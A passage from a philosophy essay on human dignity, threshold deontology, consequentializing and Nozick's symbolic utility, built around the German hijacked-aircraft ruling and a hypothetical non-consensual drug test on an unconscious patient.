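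The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the Council's volume in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, a 2008 article in The New Republic. He called dignity a "squishy, subjective notion" and thought that autonomy, the basis of informed consent, made the concept unnecessary. He also pointed out that people give up dignity all the time, as when they climb out of a small car or spread their arms for a security guard.

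First Things' *Steven Pinker's Stupid Tantrum* makes the obvious reply to Pinker, that writers on bioethics use "dignity" to mean the intrinsic value of human life, not a person's composure. A traveller being searched at an airport looks undignified for a minute, but that doesn't give the guard a right to experiment on them. If Pinker did confuse the two meanings, it was partly because the word is ambiguous.

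Autonomy may not fully replace dignity either. According to Commonweal, Paul Griffiths answered Pinker that autonomy is no more straightforward than dignity. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues that if only autonomy mattered, freely becoming a slave would not be wrong in itself, which few people other than some libertarians would accept. The same article warns that critics could get rid of "rights" by the same method, as Bentham and Marx wanted to. Some patients also have no autonomy to respect. *Dignity as recognition respect* discusses three infants at the centre of hard cases and argues that dignity extends to people like them who can't yet reason about their own lives.

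In the consent case, the patient objects that nobody asked them, and Macklin's substitute term, "autonomy", covers this objection at least as well as "dignity" does. But the substitution doesn't settle the main dispute, which is whether to treat autonomy as one more good to weigh or as a limit on weighing.

### The hijacked aircraft

Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes human dignity inviolable. In January 2005, a new Aviation Security Act allowed the defence minister to have a hijacked plane shot down if the hijackers evidently meant to kill people with it and nothing else would stop them. Lawmakers had in mind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a confused man who had circled over Frankfurt's banking district in 2003, threatening to crash into the European Central Bank. Six people who often flew challenged the law and won in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment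 of 15 February 2006* (2006).

The judges held that the federal government had no power to use military weapons in this sort of emergency. Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, notes that they could have decided the case on that ground alone. But parliament could have fixed that defect by amending the constitution, whereas no amendment may touch human dignity. Lepsius also explains that if the judges had relied on the right to life instead, they would have had to weigh the people on board against the people on the ground, because a statute can limit that right if the limit is proportionate but cannot limit dignity at all.

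The Federal Constitutional Court held that a state that shot down a hijacked plane would treat its helpless passengers as objects, just as the hijackers do, because it would kill them "as a means to save others" and decide on its own whether they lived. "As a means" is a doubtful description, because the people on the ground would be just as safe if only the hijackers were on board, so the rescue makes no use of the passengers. In that respect they are like the one worker in the trolley case and unlike the doctor's patient. The court's objection to the state deciding for the passengers doesn't depend on whether they are used, but it is broader than a ban on using people, and it is less clear which cases it covers.

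Defenders of the law argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The judges replied that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live, and that officials usually couldn't be sure the passengers were doomed. They called the idea that people who board a plane consent to its being shot down if necessary an "entirely preposterous fiction". They accepted that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but held that it may carry out that duty only by constitutional means. This is Nozick's distinction in legal form, since saving lives is a goal and dignity limits how the state may pursue it.

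The judges also relied on facts. A pilots' association told them that interceptors can't get close enough to see much, and that people usually have to guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. Lepsius adds that interceptors would need about half an hour to get into position, while a plane can cross Germany in an hour, and that aircraft lose radio contact every other day.

Uncertainty about the facts can explain only part of the ruling. Suppose a plane carrying 164 people may be about to hit a stadium holding 70,000, and will land safely if there is no attack. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected deaths are p × 70,164 if the plane flies on and 164 if it is shot down. Shooting it down saves lives in expectation whenever p is above about 0.23%. If the target were an office with 100 people in it, p would have to be above 62%. Uncertainty is therefore often a good reason not to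 shoot, but seldom when the target is a full stadium. The judges ruled out a law permitting the plane to be shot down in either case, so their decision must rest mostly on dignity. Beltran de Felipe and Rodriguez de Santiago (2007), in *Shooting Down Hijacked Airplanes?*, call this the "absolutization" of dignity.

The Federal Constitutional Court decided only that parliament may not make such killings lawful in advance. It left open how criminal law should treat someone who shot down a plane anyway, and whether citizens might have to give up their lives if an attack threatened the state itself.

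When only the attackers are on board, the judges went back to ordinary balancing. Shooting attackers doesn't treat them as objects, because it holds them responsible for what they chose to do, and they can save themselves at any time by turning away. The judges then asked whether force would be suitable, necessary and proportionate. They counted the attackers' lives, the lives on the ground and the danger from falling wreckage, and found that shooting could be justified. So the same judges who refused to weigh 164 passengers against a crowd were willing to weigh a few hijackers against it. Dignity decided which lives could go on the scales. (The provision was void even for such cases, because of the rule about military weapons.)

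### Audiences as juries

The German lawyer and writer Ferdinand von Schirach turned the question into a play, *Terror*, which opened in Berlin in 2015. A fighter pilot disobeys orders and shoots down a plane with 164 people on board to save a packed stadium. He stands trial for murder, and the audience votes on the verdict. *Guilty. Not Guilty. What's already been decided…*, a page by the theatre company Lyric Hammersmith, gives a worldwide count of 330,861 votes, with 201,705 (61%) for acquittal and 129,156 for conviction. When German television showed a film version in October 2016, 86.9% of phone and online voters chose acquittal, according to Deutsche Welle's *Hero or murderer?* (2016).

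In an interview republished by The Theatre Times, von Schirach said the acquittals didn't surprise him, because people's first impulse is to sacrifice a few to save many. He was more surprised that 40% of audiences accepted the prosecutor's complicated case.

Neither figure measures public opinion. The theatre audiences had chosen to see a play about the subject, and the television voters were those among the 6.88 million viewers who felt strongly enough to respond. The ballot also asked whether the pilot was guilty, which the judges had left open. Someone could vote to acquit because they think he did the right thing, or because they think he did wrong but doesn't belong in prison. A vote to acquit is therefore compatible with the judgment, though it seems unlikely that most voters drew this distinction.

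### The verdict on the consent case

If dignity is a limit of this kind, the doctor may not run the test. The case against the test is stronger than the case against shooting down the plane, because the patient isn't doomed, isn't obstructing anyone, and would be used as a means to the cure. The 10% risk of death makes the wrong worse, but the test would be wrong even if the drug were harmless. The view therefore doesn't need an absolute ban on exposing people to any risk of death, which would seem to forbid driving.

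Forgoing the test loses about twenty lives in expectation, and the 1,000 can fairly ask why one person's permission should matter more than that. Nozick would answer that they never had a claim on the patient's body, and that falling ill didn't give them one. They do have a claim on the doctor's efforts, so the doctor should look for volunteers, or wait for the patient to wake up and ask. If the patient agrees, the doctor may run the test, and the 19.9 lives it would save in expectation are an excellent reason to do so. If the patient refuses, perhaps selfishly, the doctor can argue with them but can't run the test.

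## Constraints that give way when enough is at stake

Many people who think the doctor must not test the drug for a 2% chance of saving 1,000 people would change their minds if the test were certain to save a million. They can't then believe that consent sets an absolute limit. They can believe in a constraint with a threshold, an amount of good at stake above which the doctor may break it. Philosophers call this view threshold deontology. ("Deontology" covers theories on which some kinds of act are wrong even when they would have the best results.)

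The legal philosopher Michael Moore took this position in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article about an Israeli commission that had largely defended the General Security Service's interrogation methods. As Larry Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore holds that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, but that it becomes permissible if the number is large enough. The view is attractive because the alternatives are so hard to believe, since someone who counts only outcomes has to torture one person to save two, while someone who believes in absolute constraints has to let a city die to avoid torturing one person.

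Moore sets the threshold very high. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) quotes him as saying that almost all, and perhaps all, of the decisions a real interrogator faces fall short of it. Moore compares a constraint to a dam, an image he credits to Raz. The dam holds back the water as it rises, but the water spills over once it reaches the top. Thomas Nagel suggested that deliberately killing an innocent person might be permissible if it were the only way to prevent something like the deaths of fifty others.

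### Why fifty and not 49?

Alexander asks whether the threshold for killing is 2 lives, or 20, or 200, or 2,000, and why. Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, develops this objection with a case in which terrorists will kill their hostages unless someone murders an innocent person. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one hostage, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves a planeload. A threshold deontologist says that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. So there seems to be a number at which the murder becomes right, yet nothing seems to justify choosing that number over the next one. These claims can't both be true if the difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

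Ellis attributes the problem to the lack of a common measure for the wrong of breaking a constraint and the good that breaking it would do. Suppose a driver breaks the speed limit on an empty road to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about how ill the passenger has to be, but they know which facts matter, because speed limits exist to prevent death and injury and the driver is speeding for the same reason. On the threshold view, however, murder is wrong in itself and not because of its results, so it's unclear how anyone could work out how many hostages would have to be saved to justify it. Some philosophers reply that a wise person would use judgment. Ellis answers that "judgment" is just a "label for a problem" unless there is something to base it on.

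Alexander also objects that people supposedly become resources for others as soon as the threshold is reached. If the threshold is 50 and there are 49 hostages, nobody may kill one person to save them, so all 49 die. With one more hostage, the killing is allowed, and only one person dies. A bystander who helped one of 50 hostages escape through a window would therefore condemn the other 49.

How bad this looks depends on what happens at the threshold. If the constraint simply switches off, killing goes from forbidden to 49 lives better than refraining. But the constraint could instead have a fixed weight that is always on the scales. Let breaking it count as the loss of *w* lives, on top of the victim's own death. Killing one person to save *n* then has a net value of:

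*n* − 1 − *w*

With *w* at 48.5, killing to save 49 is half a life worse than refraining, and killing to save 50 is half a life better. The verdict still changes suddenly, but a mistake at that point matters very little. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) answers Alexander similarly. On its account, the more stringent obligation takes priority on both sides of the threshold, which is simply the point where the duty to save people becomes the more stringent one. This makes the threshold look much less like a patch added to rescue the theory, though it doesn't explain why *w* should be 48.5.

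### Vague thresholds and varying ones

The most popular reply to Ellis is that the threshold is vague. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not, yet some people are clearly bald. Similarly, Act 1 could be clearly wrong and Act 400 clearly right with no exact point at which the murder became right.

Ellis grants that wrongness may come in degrees, but says that a vague range needs a justification as much as a precise number does. Someone who says the change happens somewhere between 50 and 60 has to explain why it doesn't happen between 7 and 20. Wide agreement about which colours to call red and which to call orange settles roughly where the boundary is. Agreement can't settle a moral question like this, because a person has to be able to conclude that their whole society is wrong. Ellis seems right about this. Vagueness explains why nobody can name the exact number,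 but it doesn't explain why the number is anywhere near 20.

Thresholds can also vary with the constraint. The philosopher Samantha Brennan points out that it takes much more to justify killing someone than to justify punching them on the nose. Likewise, most people would lie to save three lives but wouldn't murder to do so. These comparisons put the thresholds in a sensible order, but they don't establish how high any of them is.

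Brennan also limits what may count towards a threshold. Each person who benefits must have more than some minimum at stake, so no number of mild headaches could justify a murder, and at least one of them must have as much to lose as the victim. Cook objects that, on this account, nobody may remove one person's arm to save a million other people's thumbs, yet all million thumbs may count if one more person would also lose an arm. This difficulty does not arise in the consent case, because each of the 1,000 people stands to lose their life.

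Cook would place each threshold where a community's considered judgments put it on average, because threshold deontology is meant to capture common sense. He accepts that the answer may differ between cultures. Alexander had already said that even if almost everyone's intuitions supported a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why that should settle the matter. Suppose a community's average for tests without consent fell from 25 lives to 15. The doctor's test would go from wrong to right, and the only reason anyone could give the patient is that opinion had shifted, which doesn't show that the new threshold is correct.

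Ellis would rather model morality on law. Legislators can pick an arbitrary speed limit within a sensible range because the law's aim fixes that range. This approach would work for a hospital's rules, but adopting it for morality means giving up the idea that using the patient is wrong in itself, which was the reason for having the constraint.

The arbitrariness objection is serious, but it doesn't apply only to constraints. A consequentialist who cares about both pain and death has to say how many headaches are as bad as one death, and will struggle to explain why the answer isn't slightly higher. If that doesn't refute consequentialism, an unexplained *w* shouldn't refute threshold deontology either.

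### Permitted or required?

According to Alexander, Moore holds that above the threshold one is "morally permitted, and perhaps required" to break the constraint. Being permitted is very different from being required. If the test is only permitted, a doctor who refuses to run it does nothing wrong.

Cook thinks both happen, at different points. In his illustration, murdering one person is forbidden if it saves fewer than 50, optional from 50 to 100, and required above 100. He argues that when the two sides seem about equally strong, people wouldn't blame anyone for either choice. That fits the case of Jim and the captives, where many people would forgive him whether he shot or not. The middle range is hard to explain to the hostages. If saving 70 people is important enough to justify murdering someone, it seems odd that a person may decline to do it. The best explanation is probably that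 killing an innocent person is a terrible thing to have to do, and morality doesn't always demand terrible things even when it allows them. This becomes harder to defend as the number rises, which is why most people would eventually want a requirement.

Alexander's complaint about resources suggests that the victim loses all protection above the threshold. Cook replies that the act still wrongs the victim, even though it is right overall. Someone who tortured an innocent person to save a city would owe that person an apology. But if someone refused to torture one person to save another from being tortured, they wouldn't owe the second person an apology and could only be sorry for what the torturer did.

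### The weight in the consent case

The patient certainly hasn't consented, so the doctor who runs the test is certain to break the constraint, and the whole of *w* comes off the total. (Acts that only might break a constraint raise further problems.) The sum becomes:

19.9 − *w*

Running the test is better than refraining only if *w* is below 19.9, so the doctor should run it if *w* is 5 but not if it is 50. The constraint is now part of an expected-value calculation, and it still protects the patient when the expected gain is small.

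But a single weight cannot account for acts that are permitted but not required. Suppose it is optional to kill someone to save 70 people, and also optional to kill the same person to save 75. If a single ranking determines which acts are permitted, each killing must rank equal to refraining, so the two killings must rank equal to each other. Yet anyone who is going to kill that person should obviously save the 75 rather than the 70.

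Giving the constraint two weights can solve this. An act is then forbidden only if some alternative does better under both weights. With weights of 48.5 and 99.5, killing one person to save 70 comes out 20.5 lives better than refraining under the first weight and 30.5 lives worse under the second, so either choice is allowed. Killing one to save 75 does better than killing one to save 70 under both weights, so the latter is forbidden when both are options. These weights also reproduce Cook's range exactly. In the consent case, weights of 10 and 30 would leave the doctor free to run the test or not.

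### Can every theory become a ranking of outcomes?

Giving a broken constraint a negative value is an example of "consequentializing", which means restating a moral theory so that the right act is the one that brings about the highest-ranked outcome. The philosopher James Dreier gave a recipe for this in 1993, which Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*. Whatever features of an act matter in the theory are counted among its consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence, and if the prohibition is absolute, a broken promise outweighs everything else.

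To account for constraints, consequentializers also let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so under a ranking that everyone shared, Abe should break his. But Abe is specially responsible for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his above the one in which the other two keep theirs.

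People restate theories this way for different reasons. Portmore thinks it produces a better theory, because it's very plausible that people are always permitted to bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, he argues that constraints fit better into a theory of this sort than into the usual one. Dreier thinks the original theory and its restatement are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, so the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals doesn't matter. Seth Lazar restates his theory only so that he can apply decision theory to it.

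If the restatement works, no verdict about the consent case can refute every theory that ranks outcomes, but it doesn't follow that outcomes are what matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could just as easily "Kantianize" utilitarianism by saying that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. Hardly anyone would take that to show that utilitarians are really Kantians.

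### What the restatement leaves out

Brown argues that some theories can't be restated as forms of consequentialism. He defines consequentialism as the claim that there is exactly one ranking of outcomes, the same for everyone, and that an act is right if and only if its outcome ranks first or ties for first. He doesn't require that the ranking explain anything.

Theories that permit less than the best can break this rule. Brown imagines one that permits any option with at least 80% as much well-being as the best available. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the cut-off falls to 80, so the same option is right. But the option worth 100 is available in both cases. It must rank above the option worth 80, because in the first case it is right and the other is wrong, so the option worth 80 should be wrong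 in the second case too. No single ranking can therefore produce both verdicts. The optional killings in Cook's middle range raise the same problem, which is why they needed two weights.

Moral dilemmas, in which everything a person can do is wrong, don't fit either. If a theory absolutely forbids violating any right, and someone can't avoid violating some right, then all their options are forbidden. But a complete ranking of a finite list of options always has at least one at the top, and that option is permitted. Dreier responds that a theory with such dilemmas isn't plausible anyway.

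Brown's most contentious claim is that constraints can't be restated in consequentialist terms, because they give different people different aims. He doesn't accept giving each person their own ranking as a solution, since there would then be no single thing, "the good", that everyone should maximize. His objection depends partly on his definition of consequentialism, and Portmore would call a theory with such rankings consequentialist. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, goes further and argues that constraints are consistent even with value that is the same for everyone.

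Explanation is a bigger problem than definitions. W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, that is because breaking promises is wrong, not the other way round. Christopher Howard makes a similar point about someone the mafia orders to kill one stranger or see five others killed. The reason to refuse seems to lie in the stranger's value as a person, but the restated theory appeals to the agent's preference for not being the killer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on behalf of consequentializers that respect for the stranger could give the agent a duty to prefer not to use them, and that this preference could explain why the killing is wrong. This is consistent but seems roundabout, because if the stranger is owed respect, that already looks like a good enough reason not to kill them.

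### Does *w* measure anything?

Nobody can observe the weight *w* by examining the consent case. That isn't a decisive objection to using it, because much the same is true of utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory defines utilities by their role in its formula. So *w* could be a legitimate number even if it began as a summary of somebody's judgments.

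The weight *w* also has to fit judgments about new cases, though. Suppose someone thinks the test is wrong at a 2% chance of a cure but would accept it at 5%. The expected gains are 19.9 and 49.9 lives, so their *w* is between those figures. Now suppose a different test needs two unconscious patients, each with a 10% risk of death, and has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. If two breaches count twice as much as one, its value is 100 − 0.2 − 2*w*, which is positive for any *w* below 49.9. To be consistent, this person has to accept the second test. If they do, and keep agreeing with the sum in other new cases, *w* measures how much they think the missing consent matters. If they refuse, either the breaches don't add up or the weight isn't fixed.

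Emergency surgery is a harder case, because no single weight both permits an operation on an unconscious accident victim and forbids the drug test. A threshold deontologist can use one weight when the patient benefits and another when strangers do, and there may be a good reason for the difference. But that reason comes from thinking about consent, and the weights are chosen afterwards to fit it. If every awkward case could have its own weight, the formula could match any set of verdicts, and a doctor facing a new case would have to decide whether the test was wrong before knowing which weight to use.

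## Reasons that come from what an act expresses

A threshold deontologist can use *w* to state how much the missing consent matters, but not why. It may matter because of the attitude that the test conveys towards the patient, which would be an expressive reason.

Some philosophers think reasons of this kind can make an act worth doing even when it changes nothing. The clearest examples are protests that can't succeed. In "Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence" (1979), Thomas Hill asked why people should denounce a serious injustice when they have no reasonable hope of reducing it. He suggested that they may want to dissociate themselves from the wrong, especially when a group they belong to is committing it. People who keep quiet about their own government's unjust policy remain associated with it, but they can end that association by speaking out, even if the policy continues.

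### Bonhoeffer's salute

*Symbolic Value* (Adams 1997) discusses a real case from 17 June 1940. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a theologian and a leader of Protestant resistance to Hitler, was in a German seaside café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when a loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. People jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute and whispered to Bethge to do the same. He said later that they would now have to run risks for very different things, but not for that salute. He was moving from public protest to secret conspiracy, and the Nazis later executed him for his part in a plot to kill Hitler.

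Adams admires Bonhoeffer and doesn't claim that he should have refused to salute, but would like his life story better without the salute. Most people would probably have admired a refusal, even though it would have achieved nothing. Adams thinks this is because refusing is a way of being against Nazism, and being for what is good and against what is bad is a major part of virtue. Honesty doesn't explain the admiration. Few people mind the lies Bonhoeffer told as a conspirator, and someone who wouldn't use forged papers to escape the Nazis, because that would be lying, would earn much less admiration than someone who wouldn't salute.

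Adams argues that raising an arm can have moral importance even though its meaning comes entirely from convention, because people value opposition to evil and the convention only determines how they can express it. A dog can dislike harsh treatment, but it can't be against meanness in general because it has no symbols with which to take that position. People who hide their opposition to a regime for long enough may also begin to wonder whether they still oppose it or only wish they did.

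Adams thinks most modern ethical theories have little to offer helpless people. Utilitarian reasoning is useful only when someone can estimate the likely results of their options fairly reliably and at least one option has a significant chance of improving things. He suspects that Bonhoeffer met neither condition. Friends of a dying person are in a similar position, since they can't cure the illness but can still send flowers. The flowers may cheer the patient up, which a consequentialist can count as a benefit, but they do so because the patient is glad that the friends care.

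If protesting and keeping quiet had equally good results, a consequentialist would permit either, so the disagreement is about protests that have worse results than silence. Adams accepts that if a symbolic act harms its cause enough, the harm can undermine what the act expresses. If Bonhoeffer could have guaranteed the success of a plot against Hitler by pretending to be a Nazi, it would have been irresponsible to refuse the salute. If there was no realistic hope of resistance, refusing might have been the best way left to oppose the regime. Adams offers no general rule for the cases in between.

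### Nozick's formula

Robert Nozick, who had argued for side constraints in the 1970s, later tried to include symbolic reasons in decision theory. He set out his proposal in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) and developed it in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He starts with a Freudian example, a compulsive hand-washer who keeps washing because it symbolises getting rid of guilt. The great value of being free of guilt carries over to the washing. Decision theorists already accept that an act can get utility from what it causes. Nozick adds that it can also get utility from what it symbolises, and he calls this symbolic utility.

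This can be irrational, as it is for the hand-washer, but Nozick thinks that a life without any symbolic meanings would be much poorer. Treating others ethically, for example, can symbolise being a caring person or a fair one. His rule is to choose the act with the highest "decision value":

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU is causal expected utility, which depends on what the act would bring about. EEU is evidential expected utility, which uses the probability of each outcome given that the person does the act, whether or not the act causes that outcome. SU is the act's symbolic utility, and the three W's are weights.

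The difference between CEU and EEU is clearest in a puzzle called Newcomb's Problem. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes can't change what is in them and always brings an extra $1,000, so it has the higher CEU. But taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is there. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility, taking one box has an EEU of 990,000 and taking both has an EEU of 11,000.

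Nozick noticed that people lose confidence in either argument when the amounts change. Few would still take both boxes if the open one held $1, and few would leave it behind if it held $900,000, although the evidential argument favours leaving it for any amount up to $980,000. He concluded that both arguments have some legitimate force and that a rational person gives weight to each.

### A protest with numbers

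Suppose a woman is deciding whether to sign a public letter against a war that her government won't stop. If she signs, she will pay a fine, which she values at −5. If many people sign, the war's opponents will know that they aren't alone, which she values at 20. Her signature won't influence anyone else, but she is a fairly typical citizen, so her decision is evidence about theirs. She puts the chance of many signatures at 30% if she signs and 20% if she doesn't. CEU instead uses the 25% chance she assigns before deciding, because she can't affect how many others sign.

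Signing therefore has a CEU of 0.25 × 20 − 5 = 0 and an EEU of 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1. Silence has a CEU of 5 and an EEU of 4. Suppose signing also symbolises standing against the war, with a symbolic utility (SU) of 15, and she gives CEU a weight of 0.5, EEU 0.2 and SU 0.3.

| Option | CEU | EEU | SU | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | 1 | 15 | 0 + 0.2 + 4.5 = 4.7 |
| Stay silent | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 + 0.8 + 0 = 3.3 |

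Both kinds of expected utility favour silence, but she should sign because of what signing symbolises. If the fine were twice as large, the decision value of signing would fall to 1.2 and she should stay silent. (The fine counts towards both CEU and EEU. Nozick saw this problem and suggested that EEU might have to leave out whatever CEU already covers.)

### No discount for long odds

SU has no probability attached to it in the table because, according to Nozick, symbolic utilities "do not obey an expected value formula". A one-tenth chance of reaching a goal needn't have a tenth of the goal's symbolic utility, because taking that chance may not symbolise the goal at all. A doctor who runs the test is certain to use the patient without consent and has a 2% chance of saving 1,000 people. The doctor can count that chance as 2% of 1,000 lives, but can't assume that the test has 2% of the symbolic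 value of rescuing 1,000 people.

Nozick thinks certainty itself can be symbolic. People often care more about raising a chance from 90% to 100% than from 80% to 90%. He suggests this may help explain why many people choose the certain $2,400 in the Allais paradox.

An act's symbolic utility also depends on what else the person could have done. Nozick illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Cooperating can symbolise being a cooperative person only because there is something to gain by refusing. Nozick thinks cooperating symbolises this less and less if the other person keeps refusing.

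The same is true in the consent case. If the patient will wake up in a week, testing now instead of waiting to ask shows plain contempt for their permission. It shows less if the patient will never wake up and there is nobody to ask. A threshold deontologist with a fixed *w* would subtract the same amount in both situations, but the test's symbolic utility can differ between them.

### Who sets the weights?

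Nozick gives no rule for setting the weights. He says that they measure the legitimate force of each principle, not how confident someone is that it is true, and that they may vary between types of decision. He would welcome a theory that restricted them, as he would one that restricted the probabilities people assign before seeing any evidence. The review of *The Nature of Rationality* in the London Review of Books makes the same point, that his formula allows a range of decision rules and leaves the choice to the person deciding.

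That matters a great deal for the woman with the letter. If she lowers the weight on SU from 0.3 to 0.2, the decision value of signing falls to 3.2, and silence is better by a tenth of a point. She can't learn from the formula whether to sign until she has decided how much symbolism should count, which is most of what she was unsure about. But if she keeps her weights fixed, the formula gives a particular size of fine at which she has to change her mind, and she can check whether she really would.

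### Bets that mean something

The philosopher Wesley Cooper gives symbolic utility a more fundamental role in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008), which builds on a 1926 essay by Frank Ramsey. Ramsey showed how to measure people's utilities and degrees of belief from the gambles they prefer. The method has to start with gambles on what he called ethically neutral propositions, which the person doesn't care about in themselves, such as that a coin will land heads. A gamble on a football match would be ambiguous for a fan. If they prefer winning $10 if their team wins to winning $10 if it loses, they might expect a win, or they might hate to profit from a defeat.

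Cooper argues that propositions that aren't neutral in this sense closely resemble cases of symbolic utility, and that symbolic utility therefore belongs to the apparatus used to construct expected utility. He concludes that decision value should replace expected utility as the central idea in theories of how people ought to choose. Expected utility would then be an adequate approximation when nothing symbolic is at stake. Nozick's method fits this reading, since he wants people to measure utilities only in situations where their acts have no relevant symbolic connections.

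Cooper is right that anyone measuring utilities has to watch for gambles that mean something to the gambler, but it's less clear that the meaning needs its own term. If we use coin flips to set the utility scale, we can account for the fan's dislike of profiting from their team's defeat by giving that outcome a lower utility.

### Anderson's alternative to maximising

Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher, rejects maximising. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways. They use tools, admire paintings, love their friends and respect strangers, and these attitudes differ in kind, not degree. An act is rational if it adequately expresses the attitudes that the people and things involved deserve. States of affairs matter mostly because people do. On this view, a doctor should want the cure because the 1,000 sick people matter, rather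 than because a world with more survivors ranks higher.

Nozick would have the doctor assign a negative value to what the test symbolises and add it to the other values. Anderson would instead have the doctor ask whether running the test is compatible with respecting the patient, a question that may have no numerical answer. Consequences still count, because someone who gave a sick friend medicine without finding out whether it worked would show very little concern for the friend.

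The doctor ought to care about the 1,000 as well, which is an obvious difficulty for Anderson's view. The view has a fairly good answer when there are other ways to help. The doctor can look for volunteers or wait for the patient to wake up, and either would express concern for the sick without using anyone. If there is no alternative and a million people will die, "adequately express" gives the doctor much less guidance. Someone who uses *w* at least has to say at what point the constraint can be overridden.

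### Symbols that harm their own cause

Nozick allows that a person may rationally support a policy for what it symbolises even if it doesn't work. One of his examples is the minimum wage, which he suggests may symbolise helping the poor. In *Simbolismo político contraproducente*, a translation of their 2001 article "Self-Defeating Symbolism in Politics", Pincione and Tesón consider someone who supports a minimum wage in the name of the poor while believing it will hurt them. Their argument doesn't depend on whether minimum wages hurt the poor. They also describe someone who backs deregulation as a symbol of efficiency after economists have convinced them it will be inefficient.

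Pincione and Tesón see no need for a special kind of utility to explain such people. Ordinary decision theory can explain someone who plays tennis for its own sake, because playing is what they want. Likewise, a person who wants to express concern for the poor gets what they want by expressing it. Pincione and Tesón think that most political behaviour that looks self-defeating comes from ignorance, error or insincerity.

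They seem right that expressing something can be an outcome a person wants. The woman with the letter could add a suitable amount to the utility of "having signed" and drop the separate term. But her description of that outcome would have to include the options she turned down, since the meaning of signing depends on them. Nozick also objects that an act's utility can depend on the reasons for doing it. Adding that utility to the consequences changes those reasons, which may change the utility again. As with other attempts to turn moral reasons into consequences, the arithmetic may work without explaining why signing matters.

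Consistent preferences don't make the vote a good one. Suppose a law would cost poor workers $100 million, and a single vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether it passes. The expected harm from one vote is $10. Someone who values showing concern for the workers at $20 can vote for the law without inconsistency. But if millions of others do the same, the law will pass, and the workers will bear the loss while the voters get the satisfaction. That conflicts with the concern their votes were meant to express.

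Few defenders of expressive reasons would approve of the vote. By Adams's standard, the expected harm to the poor undermines it as an expression of concern for them. Nozick says that a rational person would look for an almost equally satisfying symbol without such terrible effects. Pincione and Tesón report that Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes call it absurd to suppose that judging acts by what they express requires ignoring their consequences. So the objection is strong against voters who care only about the gesture, but it doesn't apply to the woman with the letter, because her signature does nothing to prolong the war.

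### Inventing a meaning afterwards

We can explain any odd choice by saying that it must have had symbolic utility. But if the only evidence for that utility is the choice itself, nothing anyone did could count against the explanation. Pincione and Tesón therefore insist that claims about a person's rationality should rest on testable hypotheses about their aims and beliefs.

Nozick's account gives us ways to test whether someone is acting for symbolic reasons. He assumes that an act's symbolic utility can't be greater than the utility of what it symbolises, so someone who cares little about the poor can't get much from a gesture on their behalf. And if a politician is offered an equally clear way of showing concern for the poor that does them no harm, and turns it down, concern for the poor probably isn't the motive.

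People can also give one act opposite meanings. A forum post called *The Semiotic Fallacy* observes that some people oppose a border wall because it symbolises division, while others want it because it symbolises national integrity. Neither side has shown whether the wall is a good idea, and an appeal to meaning needs further argument to show that it is sound. The doctor could likewise claim that the test symbolises devotion to the sick. But what an act conveys to others depends largely on shared conventions. In medicine, people convey permission by giving consent, and the doctor's noble intentions can't change that.

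Conventions about what an act expresses make it harder to invent a meaning for the act, but they don't make the meaning worth respecting. Men once killed each other in duels because refusing a challenge was, by convention, dishonourable.

### Clean hands at whose expense?

Critics also accuse people who act for symbolic reasons of caring more about their own purity than about anyone they might help. Williams faced a similar charge over Jim's reluctance to shoot a captive. Adams concedes that it would be selfish always to put what one's life expresses ahead of its effects on others. But he replies that people are potential friends and allies as well as useful or harmful to each other, so it matters to them what others are for and against. A persecuted family might care a great deal that a neighbour had refused to salute, even if the refusal did nothing to protect them.

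It also matters who pays. The woman with the letter pays her own fine, so it would be unfair to call her self-indulgent. If the government fined her neighbours instead, they could reasonably ask why they should pay for her gesture.

In the consent case, the loss from the doctor's refusal falls on the 1,000 sick people. If the doctor refuses only to keep a clean record, the charge of self-indulgence is fair, because 19.9 expected lives is an enormous loss to accept for that. The doctor has a better reason to refuse for the patient's sake, which is that the patient isn't the doctor's to use. But that reason depends on the patient having some right or status that the test would violate. Just as saluting Hitler was shameful because Nazism was evil, testing the drug expresses contempt for the patient only if the patient is entitled to be asked. Someone who thinks that only outcomes count will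 deny that the patient has any such entitlement when 1,000 lives are at stake, so pointing out what the test expresses won't change their mind.

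## Comparing options without a common scale

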